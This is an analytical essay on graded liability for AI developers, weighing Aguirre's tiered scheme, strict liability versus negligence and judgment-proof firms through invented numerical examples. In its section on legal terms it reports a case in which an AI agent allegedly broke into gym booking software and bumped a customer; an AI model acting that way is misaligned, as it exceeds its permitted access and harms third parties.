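# Whether graded liability can steer AI firms from agents toward tools

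## The proposal and the argument behind it

Graded liability is a proposed rule under which a company would owe more for harm done by its artificial intelligence (AI) system the more autonomous, general and capable the system is. Supporters want the rule to compensate victims and to steer the industry. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts on the world with little human direction. A tool is an AI system narrow, passive or limited enough for a person to direct what it does. Supporters hope that if companies owe more for harm by agents than for harm by tools, research and investment will move toward tools.

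Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can spend the next few years building either an agent that would earn $10bn or a tool that would earn $6bn. The agent would do about $1bn of ordinary harm to other people and carry a 1% chance of a $500bn catastrophe, which adds an average of $5bn in harm. The tool would do $0.2bn of harm, with no chance of catastrophe. If the firm pays for none of this harm, it builds the agent and is $4bn better off. If it pays for all of it, it can expect to keep $4bn from the agent or $5.8bn from the tool, so it builds the tool. Economists say that such a firm has internalised the harm, meaning that it bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others and so counts it when deciding.

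Most of the change comes from the catastrophe. The two products differ by only $0.8bn in ordinary harm, far too little to outweigh $4bn of profit.

### The legal terms

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person make whoever caused the injury pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and bumped a customer who had a place. If that customer sued the developer over the lost place, the suit would be a tort claim.

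Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance if it released the agent without checking whether it breaks into websites. Under strict liability, it pays even if its testing was faultless. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) gives the classic example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack, where the maker owes damages however careful the factory was. She also shows that "strict" product liability in the United States is often less strict than its name suggests. When a plaintiff claims that the design itself is dangerous, most courts weigh the product's benefits against its risks, which is close to a negligence test. Calling an AI system a product therefore doesn't settle how strictly its maker is liable. A purer form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous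 activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbours' broken windows, and nobody has to prove that the dynamite was defective.

Joint and several liability means the victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. If one company trained the model and another built the booking agent on top of it, the bumped customer can claim the full amount from the richer company, and the two companies must then divide it between themselves.

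For steering, the most important distinction is between care level and activity level. Drivers take more care by slowing down and reduce their activity level by leaving the car at home. Similarly, an AI developer takes more care by testing an agent for longer and reduces its activity level by building fewer agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the case for care at a hearing in September 2026, predicting that companies facing liability would pay more attention to how they develop and train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Steering requires more, because a company has to give up a profitable agent and make something else, even if the agent is carefully built.

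### Aguirre's scheme

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre developed the idea into a legal scheme. He is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he wrote the essay in his own name. He wants governments to block artificial general intelligence (AGI) until developers can show that it is safe. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He does not think liability is enough alone, so he also proposes three other measures: reporting of computing power, caps on it, and a licensing system.

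Appendix C of the essay proposes that the law treat building and running a system with all three properties as "abnormally dangerous". The model's creators and hosts, but not its end users, would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for any harm it causes. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

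Other systems fall back to the ordinary standard, which in the United States means fault. A developer gets there through a safe harbour, an exemption that it can claim by meeting set conditions. Appendix C lists five kinds of system that qualify:

- Small: the model stays under a computing threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's proposed caps, so at most 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.
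- Weak: roughly, it performs below human experts at the tasks its developer intends it for.
- Narrow: it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- Passive: it has very little ability, even after modest modification, to act or to carry out complex multistep work without direct human control.
- Guaranteed safe: its developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm.

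Credible estimates of computing power are enough for the first of these. The rest require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and an agency or an accredited auditor must approve it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof. This lets a firm learn which standard applies to it before anyone gets hurt, and possibly before it has spent much on the project.

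Aguirre gives an example for each missing property. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and it stays under the considerable regulation it already faces, with no enhanced liability. A trustworthy personal assistant is general and autonomous but weak, so its maker faces a lower level of liability, as does the maker of a highly capable, general system that is passive. A safe harbour would be even easier to claim for a system that lacks two of the three properties. He compares this approach to the transport of hazardous materials, where American law already imposes strict liability for explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste. If the threat of damages does not deter a company, he wants judges to have explicit power to issue injunctions to halt work that clearly endangers the public.

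The grading thus amounts to one large step, from fault to strict liability, with personal liability added. That step does not cleanly separate agents from tools. A developer can avoid the top level by giving up whichever property it values least, and a firm that kept autonomy but gave up breadth would still be selling agents, though narrower ones. A developer could also try to prove that a full agent is safe. Aguirre would accept that result, since he expects and hopes that companies will not develop AGI unless they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable.

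A leading developer has fewer options than the list suggests. A capable chat model that a customer can turn into an agent with a little extra software probably fails the test for passivity, given the wording on modest modification. The "weak" safe harbour is also nearly unavailable to frontier models. Appendix D, which defines the three properties for licensing purposes, classes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as strong in intelligence, and the best models of late 2026 are well past o3. The remaining options are narrowness, real passivity or a proof of safety.

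In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025) uses law and economics to conclude that AI mostly resembles traditional products. He thinks its complexity and opacity call for targeted changes to tort law, and that a new framework would be an overreaction. But he limits his analysis to "weak" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks and lack general intelligence. This excludes the systems Aguirre's top level is meant for, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

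### The law in late 2026

No statute in force in late 2026 appears to grade liability for AI systems by how autonomous they are. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) found no US federal statute on AI-agent liability as of that November. The closest enacted law is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. According to the think tank interface, it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

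The British rule changes who pays but does not specify how strict the standard is. Interface proposes the same shift for AI agents, graded over five levels. The user remains largely liable at the lowest two levels, while developers and providers bear more of the liability at the highest.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A graded rule would therefore have to come from a legislature, and most pending bills tie liability to other criteria. The federal AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, does single out agents, but it covers only hacking and uses a fault standard. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would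 be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would impose strict liability on chatbot providers for injuries to users, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. If both passed, a simple chatbot could face a stricter standard than an agent that hacks a bank, which is roughly the reverse of what Aguirre wants. In Illinois, a bill that OpenAI supports would instead limit developers' liability for large-scale harm, on conditions that Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) sets out.

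Even the model bill from Aguirre's own Future of Life Institute does not base liability on autonomy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), written for American states, would make developers strictly, jointly and severally liable for catastrophes, such as a hundred deaths or more than $1bn of property damage within a year. It applies to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and to models that work across at least two cognitive domains and could cause harm on that scale. It excludes single-task models. Developers would be just as liable for a passive model as for an autonomous one of the same breadth and power. The bill mentions autonomy only to bar developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted on its own.

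The omission would not change the invented firm's choice. Under the model bill, its expected liability for catastrophe would be $5bn with the agent and zero with the tool. If it takes reasonable care, it also owes nothing for ordinary harm. The tool would then still be more profitable, netting $6bn against the agent's $5bn. Where agents do more damage than tools, strict liability makes them more expensive for the firm even without an autonomy tier. The tier mainly spares the tool's maker from paying for harm that reasonable care could not prevent, which is worth at most $0.2bn in the example.

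### The steering argument in eight premises

Aguirre's expectation that companies will turn away from AGI rests on a chain of assumptions, which he does not list. Written out for a firm choosing between an agent and a tool, they are these:

1. The rule creates a liability gap. The firm expects to owe more for building the agent than for building the tool. In the example the gap is at least $5.8bn if the agent's maker is strictly liable for all harm.
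2. The firm can pay. A company with $100bn to its name cannot hand over $500bn, and the part that it can't pay gives it no reason to hold back.
3. It weighs rare catastrophes properly. The managers have to treat a 1% chance of a $500bn loss as a $5bn cost today, and not as something that won't happen.
4. The gap exceeds the agent's extra profit, even in a race. The extra profit is $4bn in the example, but it could be many times that for a firm that expects the first working agent to take most of the market.
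5. Payment comes soon enough to influence the people who make the decision. Aguirre himself expects lawsuits to take years.
6. No defence removes the liability. In some legal systems a producer can escape by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.
7. Liability reaches whoever chooses the research. If the company that deploys an agent pays and the company that trained it does not, the cost may never reach the laboratory where someone picked the agent over the tool.
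8. Research responds. The firm moves people and money to tools, where it might instead have bought insurance, rewritten its contracts or trained the same agent in another country.

The argument can survive the failure of one premise if the gap is large enough. Suppose the invented firm counts the ordinary harm in full but discounts the catastrophe. It still prefers the tool as long as it counts at least 64% of the $5bn. But discounts multiply. Suppose the firm takes off a fifth because it could not pay the whole judgment, another fifth because the event seems remote, and another because the bill would arrive years later. Any one of these discounts alone would leave its choice unchanged, but with all three it counts only 51% and builds the agent.

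A successful defence has a more abrupt effect. Once the firm is confident that a court would excuse it from paying for the catastrophe, the gap drops to $0.8bn and the firm easily favours the agent. Much the same happens if another company bears the liability instead. Arithmetic about one firm's choice cannot establish the last premise, that researchers will follow the money toward tools. The evidence for that has to come from industries where liability has already changed, or failed to change, what companies invent.

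## How liability can change what kind of system a firm builds

The type of liability rule largely determines whether a firm pays more in liability for a carefully built agent than for a carefully built tool. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, explains why.

### Care and activity

Shavell imagines drivers who may hit pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence, a careful driver has no financial reason to consider this remaining risk when deciding whether to drive, so he will make even trivial trips. Under strict liability, he drives carefully and also skips trips that aren't worth the risk.

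*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives a numerical example of this. Suppose careful driving costs the driver $50 a trip and still leaves $70 of expected harm to other people. The trip benefits society only if it is worth more than $120 to him. Under strict liability he makes exactly those trips. Under negligence he counts only the $50, so he also makes trips worth between $50 and $120.

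In the 1980 model, x is the level of care and y is the level of activity. The activity is worth a(x, y) to the injurer after the cost of care, and each unit of it causes l(x) of expected harm. Social welfare is highest when a(x, y) − y·l(x) is as large as possible. A strictly liable injurer pays y·l(x), so he maximises the same quantity. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care isn't liable, so he maximises a(x, y) alone. He increases his activity until one more unit is worth nothing to him, even though each unit still causes l(x) of expected harm. The activity level can be zero, so the model also covers a firm's decision about whether to build agents at all.

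For businesses, the effect works through prices. Strictly liable taxi firms raise fares to cover expected accidents, so people take fewer taxis. Under negligence, fares don't include the cost of those accidents, and people ride too much. This is Shavell's result for harm to strangers. If the victims are customers who know how risky the product is, they consider that risk when deciding whether to buy, and negligence works as well as strict liability. The gym customer who lost a place to someone else's AI agent was a stranger to the developer. Users have much less reason to avoid an agent that harms other people than one that harms them.

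Liability can raise prices without changing what companies do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that pay for access to another company's AI model. If the provider becomes liable for accidents, it raises its access fees, and everyone's investment and profits stay the same. That result concerns investment rather than a choice between two kinds of product, but it suggests that liability can steer firms from agents toward tools only if buyers can use a tool in place of the agent. Similarly, in his 2018 article, Shavell expects that if strict liability made it more expensive to ship dangerous materials by rail, some buyers would switch to nearer suppliers or less dangerous materials.

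For Shavell, activity matters only because courts leave it out of the standard of due care. By that test, the choice between building an agent and building a tool is mostly one of activity. A court can ask whether a developer tested its agent properly, but it will rarely find that the developer was negligent to build an agent in the first place, because it would have to know what agents are worth to everyone who uses them. Safety research can also fall outside the standard. If courts don't examine how much a firm spends on it, a firm that meets the standard will tend to spend too little.

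A plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have used a narrower design for the job. A court that agreed would be treating the choice of a tool over an agent as part of due care. Courts seem more likely to agree in a case about a booking assistant than in one about a company's decision to spend three years on general-purpose agents.

Courts could also use negligence to steer firms somewhat toward tools by requiring more care. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best negligence standard is stricter than it would be if care were the only concern, because costly precautions make the activity less attractive. To make the invented firm choose its tool over an agent that would earn $4bn more, courts would have to require over $4bn more in precautions for the agent. Shavell also suggests keeping negligence and taxing the activity, which for AI would mean taxing agents.

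American law poses a further obstacle to strict liability. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it is highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, while driving fails the second. A gas network run by a single company may fail it too, since its pipes are everywhere. AI agents could therefore stop qualifying just as they became common enough to do the most damage. In 2018 Shavell argued that the second condition is a mistake, since a blasting firm's incentives are the same however many other firms blast. He found no other country that uses it. A statute could avoid the problem by naming the AI systems it covers, as Aguirre proposes.

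### The firm's decision rule

The firm builds the agent if the agent's extra profit is larger than the liability gap. With P for profit, L for expected liability, and A and T for agent and tool, it builds the agent if

P(A) − P(T) > L(A) − L(T).

For the invented firm, the left side is $4bn and the right side depends on the liability rule. The amounts below are in billions of dollars and apply if the firm takes reasonable care and can pay whatever it owes.

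| Rule | Agent | Tool | Liability gap | Firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | 10 | 6 | 0 | Agent |
| Strict liability for both | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 5.8 | Tool |
| Strict liability for the agent, negligence for the tool | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 | 6 | 6 | Tool |
| Strict liability for both, but only for ordinary harm | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 0.8 | Agent |

Under negligence, a careful firm decides as though there were no liability. Strict liability opens nearly the whole gap, with or without grading.

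Strict liability rewards any way of avoiding harm, and building a tool is only one way. Suppose the firm could spend $1bn on extra safety work that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%. The agent would then earn $10bn, less $1bn for the safety work, $1bn for ordinary harm and $2bn for the remaining catastrophe risk. That leaves $6bn, slightly more than the tool would earn, so the firm would build a safer agent. This result would satisfy an economist, but not someone who wants fewer agents, however safe their makers believe them to be.

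Strict liability also doesn't stop a firm from building something profitable enough. Judge Richard Posner and other writers on law and economics, whom Shavell criticises in the 2018 article, hold that strict liability does little to reduce activities that people value highly. They use this to defend the rule that exempts common activities from strict liability, assuming that common activities are usually the valuable ones. Shavell sees no good evidence for that assumption, but the point about highly valued activities is sound and applies to agents. If the hypothetical agent earned $14bn instead of $10bn, its extra profit would be $8bn, and the firm would build it and accept the liability.

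### Autonomy as a design choice

Firms can usually choose how much autonomy to give a product. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) present an economic model in which a firm makes a product that partly runs itself, such as a self-driving car, and decides how autonomous to make it and how much research to do. The AI, like a human user, can make mistakes that hurt third parties. It may also bring an extreme risk, meaning a harm so large that making the firm pay for all of it is impractical.

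Under these assumptions, a firm can easily give its system too much autonomy. The firm pays for ordinary accidents but for only part of the extreme risk, so additional autonomy costs it less than it costs society. Chen and Hua propose making the firm pay more than the actual harm when ordinary accidents happen.

In the last row of the table, the firm pays for ordinary harm but not for the catastrophe, and it builds the agent. If courts awarded five times the ordinary harm, the firm would owe $5bn for the agent or $1bn for the tool, and would net $5bn either way. Any higher multiple would make the tool more profitable, without anyone trying to collect $500bn.

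Higher damages can also reduce research. A plausible reason is that a company gains less from improving its product's AI when the product runs autonomously less often. Chen and Hua find that society can still benefit, because the gain from less excessive autonomy may outweigh the lost research.

If research makes the AI safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can bring about both the right level of autonomy and the right balance of research. If the research targets extreme risk specifically, no liability rule in the model achieves both. When the invented firm pays five times damages, preventing $1 of ordinary harm saves it $5. Halving the chance of catastrophe would spare the public $2.5bn in expected harm but save the firm nothing. If its engineers found a way to halve the agent's ordinary harm, the agent would net $7.5bn against the tool's $5bn, and the firm would go back to the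 agent, whose risk of catastrophe would be unchanged.

In the version of their paper published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability in this case. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan raises a separate concern about such research in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks.

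Chen and Hua's useful idea for steering is that a rule can discourage autonomy without making anyone pay for a catastrophe. Such a rule works only if the systems that pose the greatest extreme risk also do the most ordinary harm. That may be true of cars, but a general-purpose agent might behave almost perfectly in daily use and still carry a small chance of disaster. If the hypothetical agent did only $0.3bn of ordinary harm, five times damages would produce a gap of just $0.5bn between it and the tool.

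In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) model a monopoly that designs robots with two modes. When the robot runs itself, the designer is liable for accidents under product liability and can reduce them through maintenance. When a person drives it, the user is liable under ordinary tort law and can reduce accidents by taking care. Both parties take the right precautions whether the rule is negligence or strict liability, but the monopoly may invest too much or too little in research under either rule.

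In the model, research reaches the best level only when three conditions hold at once. The monopoly must charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, a regulator must set total output at the socially best level, and courts must apply strict liability to both designer and user. The first condition matters because a company that charges everyone the same price can't collect all the value its research creates for its keenest customers, so it has less reason to invest. No real market is likely to meet all three conditions.

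A published version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025), focuses on research that raises the robot's autonomy. Langlais and Li find that the best combination of rules for autonomy and output depends on the size of the market, and that using strict liability throughout is never clearly best. This seems to contradict Shavell, who found strict liability efficient when businesses harm strangers who can do little to protect themselves. But Shavell assumed many competing sellers, while Langlais and Li assume one and include the robot's user, whose behaviour the law also has to influence.

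Frontier AI, where a handful of companies lead, fits neither assumption well. Shavell's result supports the claim that strict liability makes a dangerous product less attractive to build, but it doesn't guarantee the right amount of research into autonomy. Neither model supports expecting research to fall in proportion to the liability a legislature imposes.

### Steps and smooth scales

A legislature could make liability rise smoothly with a system's autonomy, rather than in one large step as in Aguirre's scheme, and firms would design their systems differently in response.

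Suppose the invented firm could build any system between its tool and its agent, on an autonomy scale from 0 to 10. Each point adds $0.4bn of profit. Expected harm, in billions of dollars, is 0.2 plus 0.058 times the square of the autonomy level, so it rises slowly at first and then faster.

| Autonomy | Profit ($bn) | Expected harm ($bn) | Profit minus harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the tool) | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
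| 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 (the agent) | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

If the firm pays for all the harm at every level, it chooses level 3.4, which is also best for society in this example. Suppose instead that the law imposes strict liability from level 7 upward and negligence below it. A careful firm will stop just short of 7, where it keeps almost all of the $8.8bn and pays for none of the roughly $3bn of expected harm. Without the step to strict liability, the firm would have gone to 10 and done twice as much harm, but the step gives it no reason to go further below 7.

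A step at 3.4 would work as well as the smooth scale, but the legislature would need to know the profits and harms at every level to put it there. It wouldn't need to know them under strict liability for all systems, because a firm's expected damages rise automatically with the harm it expects to do. In that sense strict liability is already a graded rule, and a smoother one than a set of tiers.

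A step in liability has some advantages. Crossing it would cost the invented firm $3bn at once, so the firm is unlikely to drift across it through small upgrades. Engineers can also design to a clear line more easily than to the prospect of a future damages award.

A weakness of graded liability is that firms can design systems to stay within the limits for lighter liability without making them less dangerous. A developer could train a model just under Aguirre's computing threshold and make up the difference with better data or more computing power when the model runs. Autonomy is harder to measure than computing power and probably easier to disguise. An agent could ask its user to click "approve" after every fifty actions, and the developer could keep a record of the clicks as proof of human control even if the user never read what they were approving.

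*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) studies a close parallel in health care, "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both the medical recommendations their AI gives and the record on which their liability will later depend. The best liability rule may be a safe harbour, a continuous warranty, ordinary negligence or no liability, depending on what incentives that record can support. A liability tier based on human supervision would also let developers shape the record if their own logs were the main evidence of supervision.

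Aguirre's test for passivity and his demand for outside approval guard against some of this. More tiers, as interface proposes, would also help, because a firm saves less by staying just under a small step in liability than a large one. But each extra tier adds a boundary for firms to design around and courts to argue about.

### Benefits that developers can't charge for

In the 2018 article, Shavell answers the common complaint that strict liability discourages useful activities. He replies that it discourages those whose harm outweighs their benefit, and that this is its purpose. The example of the invented firm fits his reply as long as the firm's profit measures what each product is worth, because society is then $1.8bn better off with the tool.

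But some of an AI system's benefits may go to people who never pay its developer. An agent that helped a laboratory find a treatment could be worth far more to patients than the laboratory paid to use it. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm its system caused but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason to prefer negligence for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. He thinks negligence accounts better for benefits to outsiders, because a court can consider them when it decides what a reasonable developer would have done.

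Benefits to outsiders can change which system is better for society in the example. If the agent brought outsiders $3bn more in benefits than the tool did, society would be $1.2bn better off with the agent, but the strictly liable firm would still build the tool.

Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits firms bring to outsiders. He describes a blasting company that does $5,000 of harm on each job and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefit. Ideally it would pay the difference, $4,000. Under strict liability alone it pays $5,000, and under negligence it pays nothing if it is careful. Adding a $1,000 subsidy to strict liability brings its net payment to $4,000. Negligence leads to the right payment only if the benefit equals the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability for advanced AI, also wants subsidies to reward such benefits.

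When a firm chooses between two products, negligence can lead to the right choice without such a coincidence. Under negligence, the firm in the example builds the agent, which is right if the agent's additional benefit to outsiders exceeds $1.8bn, while strict liability without a subsidy leads it to build the tool, which is right if that benefit is smaller. Strict liability with a subsidy equal to that benefit leads to the right choice in both cases.

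Ramakrishnan answers that only finely targeted subsidies would work. In the example, a $3bn grant for any AI product would raise the agent's net to $7bn and the tool's to $8.8bn, so the firm would still build the tool. A grant for agents alone would lead it to build the agent, but would pay as much for an agent that writes spam as for one that helps to find medicines. The same general-purpose model might do both, depending on the customer. Officials would need to know who benefits from each use and by how much, and companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate those benefits.

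This is a serious practical objection to Shavell's solution. It is less persuasive as an argument for negligence, because judges would need much of the same information. To credit a developer with the benefits its agent brings to outsiders, a court has to estimate them, usually from evidence that the two sides in one lawsuit have chosen to present. Shavell also argues that courts leave activity levels out of the negligence standard because they lack such information. When a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, the court has therefore assessed only how carefully it built the agent, not whether the agent does more good than harm.

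## Harms larger than a firm can pay for

The invented firm's $5bn liability for catastrophe is an average. In 99 cases out of 100 it would owe nothing, and in the other it would owe $500bn, which very few companies could pay. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it could owe. Victims bear the damages it can't pay, and those damages have no influence on its decisions.

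### The asset cap

J. S. Summers analysed how limited assets affect behaviour in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), using a model without insurance. Shavell added insurance in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and gave a simple example of the effect. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100m of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

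In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care an injurer takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, ℓ is the harm and y is the injurer's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)·ℓ is as small as possible. A strictly liable injurer's expected liability is p(x) multiplied by ℓ or y, whichever is smaller. If y is less than ℓ, an injurer who cares only about average outcomes therefore minimises x + p(x)·y. It takes too little care, and none at all if y is small enough. It also goes ahead with any activity whose benefit exceeds x + p(x)·y, even if that benefit is less than x + p(x)·ℓ.

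If the invented firm has $50bn of assets, it counts the catastrophe as 1% of that, or $0.5bn. The table shows the firm's choice at different levels of assets, in billions of dollars, assuming that both products are under strict liability and that the firm can always pay for ordinary harm.

| Assets | Catastrophe liability it counts | Agent nets | Tool nets | Firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.8 | Agent |
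| 200 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 | Agent |
| 320 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Either |
| 500 or more | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |

The firm needs more than $320bn before it prefers the tool. If the tool's maker were liable only for negligence, as under graded liability, the firm would need more than $300bn.

The cap also weakens a firm's financial incentive to make the agent safer. The $1bn of safety work that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.4% would save $3bn in expected damages for a firm that could pay in full. It would save a firm with $50bn only $0.3bn, so that firm won't do it. Reducing the size of the catastrophe from $500bn to $100bn would save that firm nothing, because it could pay neither amount in full.

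Liability fails here because the harm comes all at once. If the agent carried a 10% chance of a $50bn accident instead, the average harm would still be $5bn, but a firm with $50bn would count the full $5bn and build the tool.

The firm is unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance. A fair premium for $500bn of cover would be $5bn, and $4.5bn of that would pay for damages the firm could never have paid itself. Shavell shows that an injurer who cares only about average outcomes won't buy such cover unless the law requires it.

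### Why steeper grading doesn't raise the cap

Suppose a legislature doubled the damages for agents at the top level of a graded scheme. After a catastrophe, a firm with $50bn would owe $1tn instead of $500bn, but it would lose $50bn either way.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008), in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers*, distinguish a cap set by the firm's assets from a proportional reduction in liability, which arises when some victims never sue. Higher damages can make up for a proportional reduction. If only one victim in five sues, awarding five times the harm makes the firm's average payment equal the harm. Higher damages can't make up for the cap, because the firm is already paying everything it has.

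Steeper grading can still work through harm that the firm can afford, as in Chen and Hua's proposal to raise damages for ordinary accidents. The firm would switch to the tool if courts awarded more than 3.5 times the ordinary harm done by agents, assuming it had $50bn of assets and the tool's maker was liable only for negligence. But if the agent did only $0.3bn of ordinary harm, the multiple would have to be almost twelve. And the top level of Aguirre's scheme is meant for the systems most likely to do harm that no developer could pay for.

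### Taking care in the shadow of bankruptcy

When a disaster would bankrupt a firm, strict liability may also make the firm less careful than negligence would. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1tn of assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1tn in property damage, or in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of $5tn. Under strict liability it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. Its lawyers could then tell management that good testing offers some protection against bankruptcy.

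Shavell's model gives the same result. Due care removes liability altogether under negligence, but under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

Ramakrishnan gives another example, detailed enough to test how large this advantage is. A developer with $5bn of assets has a 2% chance of doing $200bn of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns give the calculated cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

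| Safety spending ($m) | Chance of disaster | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus what a strictly liable firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society would want the $200m programme, but a strictly liable firm buys the $10m one. If courts treat the $50m programme as reasonable care, a firm under negligence will buy it, since $50m with no liability is cheaper than $60m. If courts required the $200m programme, the firm would do better to spend $10m and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence gives the developer too weak an incentive to adopt the $200m programme, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant.

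The firm would need more than $30bn of assets to choose the $200m programme under negligence, and more than $37.5bn under strict liability. Negligence therefore induces some firms with fewer assets to choose the programme, but a very poor firm will ignore a demanding standard under either rule.

Some economists doubt that negligence has the advantage. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that Shavell's result depends on care taking effort rather than money. If care costs money, as AI safety work does, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that if a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions cost the firm less than their price. But he adds, following Shavell, that this matters little when accidents are rare. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy,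 $1bn of safety work still costs the firm about $0.99bn, so the objection has little force for catastrophes.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that a negligence rule can do worse than strict liability if a negligent firm pays only for harm that its negligence caused. A developer with poor safeguards could then escape liability for a cyberattack that good ones would not have stopped.

None of this steers a firm toward tools if careful firms owe nothing for the harm their agents cause. Ramakrishnan believes courts could find that releasing a sufficiently dangerous AI system is negligent in itself. He cites a British judge's remark in a 1951 case that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. If a court took that view of the agent in the invented example, the firm could escape liability by building the tool. But with $50bn of assets,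 it would save only $1.5bn on average by doing so, and the agent earns $4bn more, so it would still build the agent. It would do the same if a legislature moved agents from negligence to strict liability, and it might then be less careful with the agent.

### What AI companies could pay

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company alone could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn.

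Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is less worried. He asks whether leading developers could pay $20bn, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thinks a $20bn bill is very unlikely to bankrupt them. He thinks it could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise more money. He concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share, probably distort the industry's behaviour more than firms' inability to pay for large harms.

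That benchmark makes sense in a paper about insurance, but it is only 4% of the hypothetical catastrophe. A company with $200bn of net assets could easily pay $20bn and would still build the agent. A disaster as costly as the pandemic would far exceed what even the insurance industry could pay. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1tn.

Trout used OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300bn. In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500bn, which on paper put it well above the $320bn threshold.

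But a valuation is an estimate of what future profits are worth, not money that the company can pay to victims. To raise $500bn, OpenAI would have to sell shares or borrow just after its agent had caused a catastrophe, when customers might be leaving and governments might be shutting its products down. Trout thinks its assets are mostly algorithms, branding, know-how and staff. Such assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and Californian law lets the staff leave for a competitor. Computer chips should hold their value better, but they are worth far less than the companies that use them. In mid-2025, when investors valued Elon Musk's xAI at $80bn, Trout estimated that the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer were worth about $4bn, and he wasn't sure that xAI owned them.

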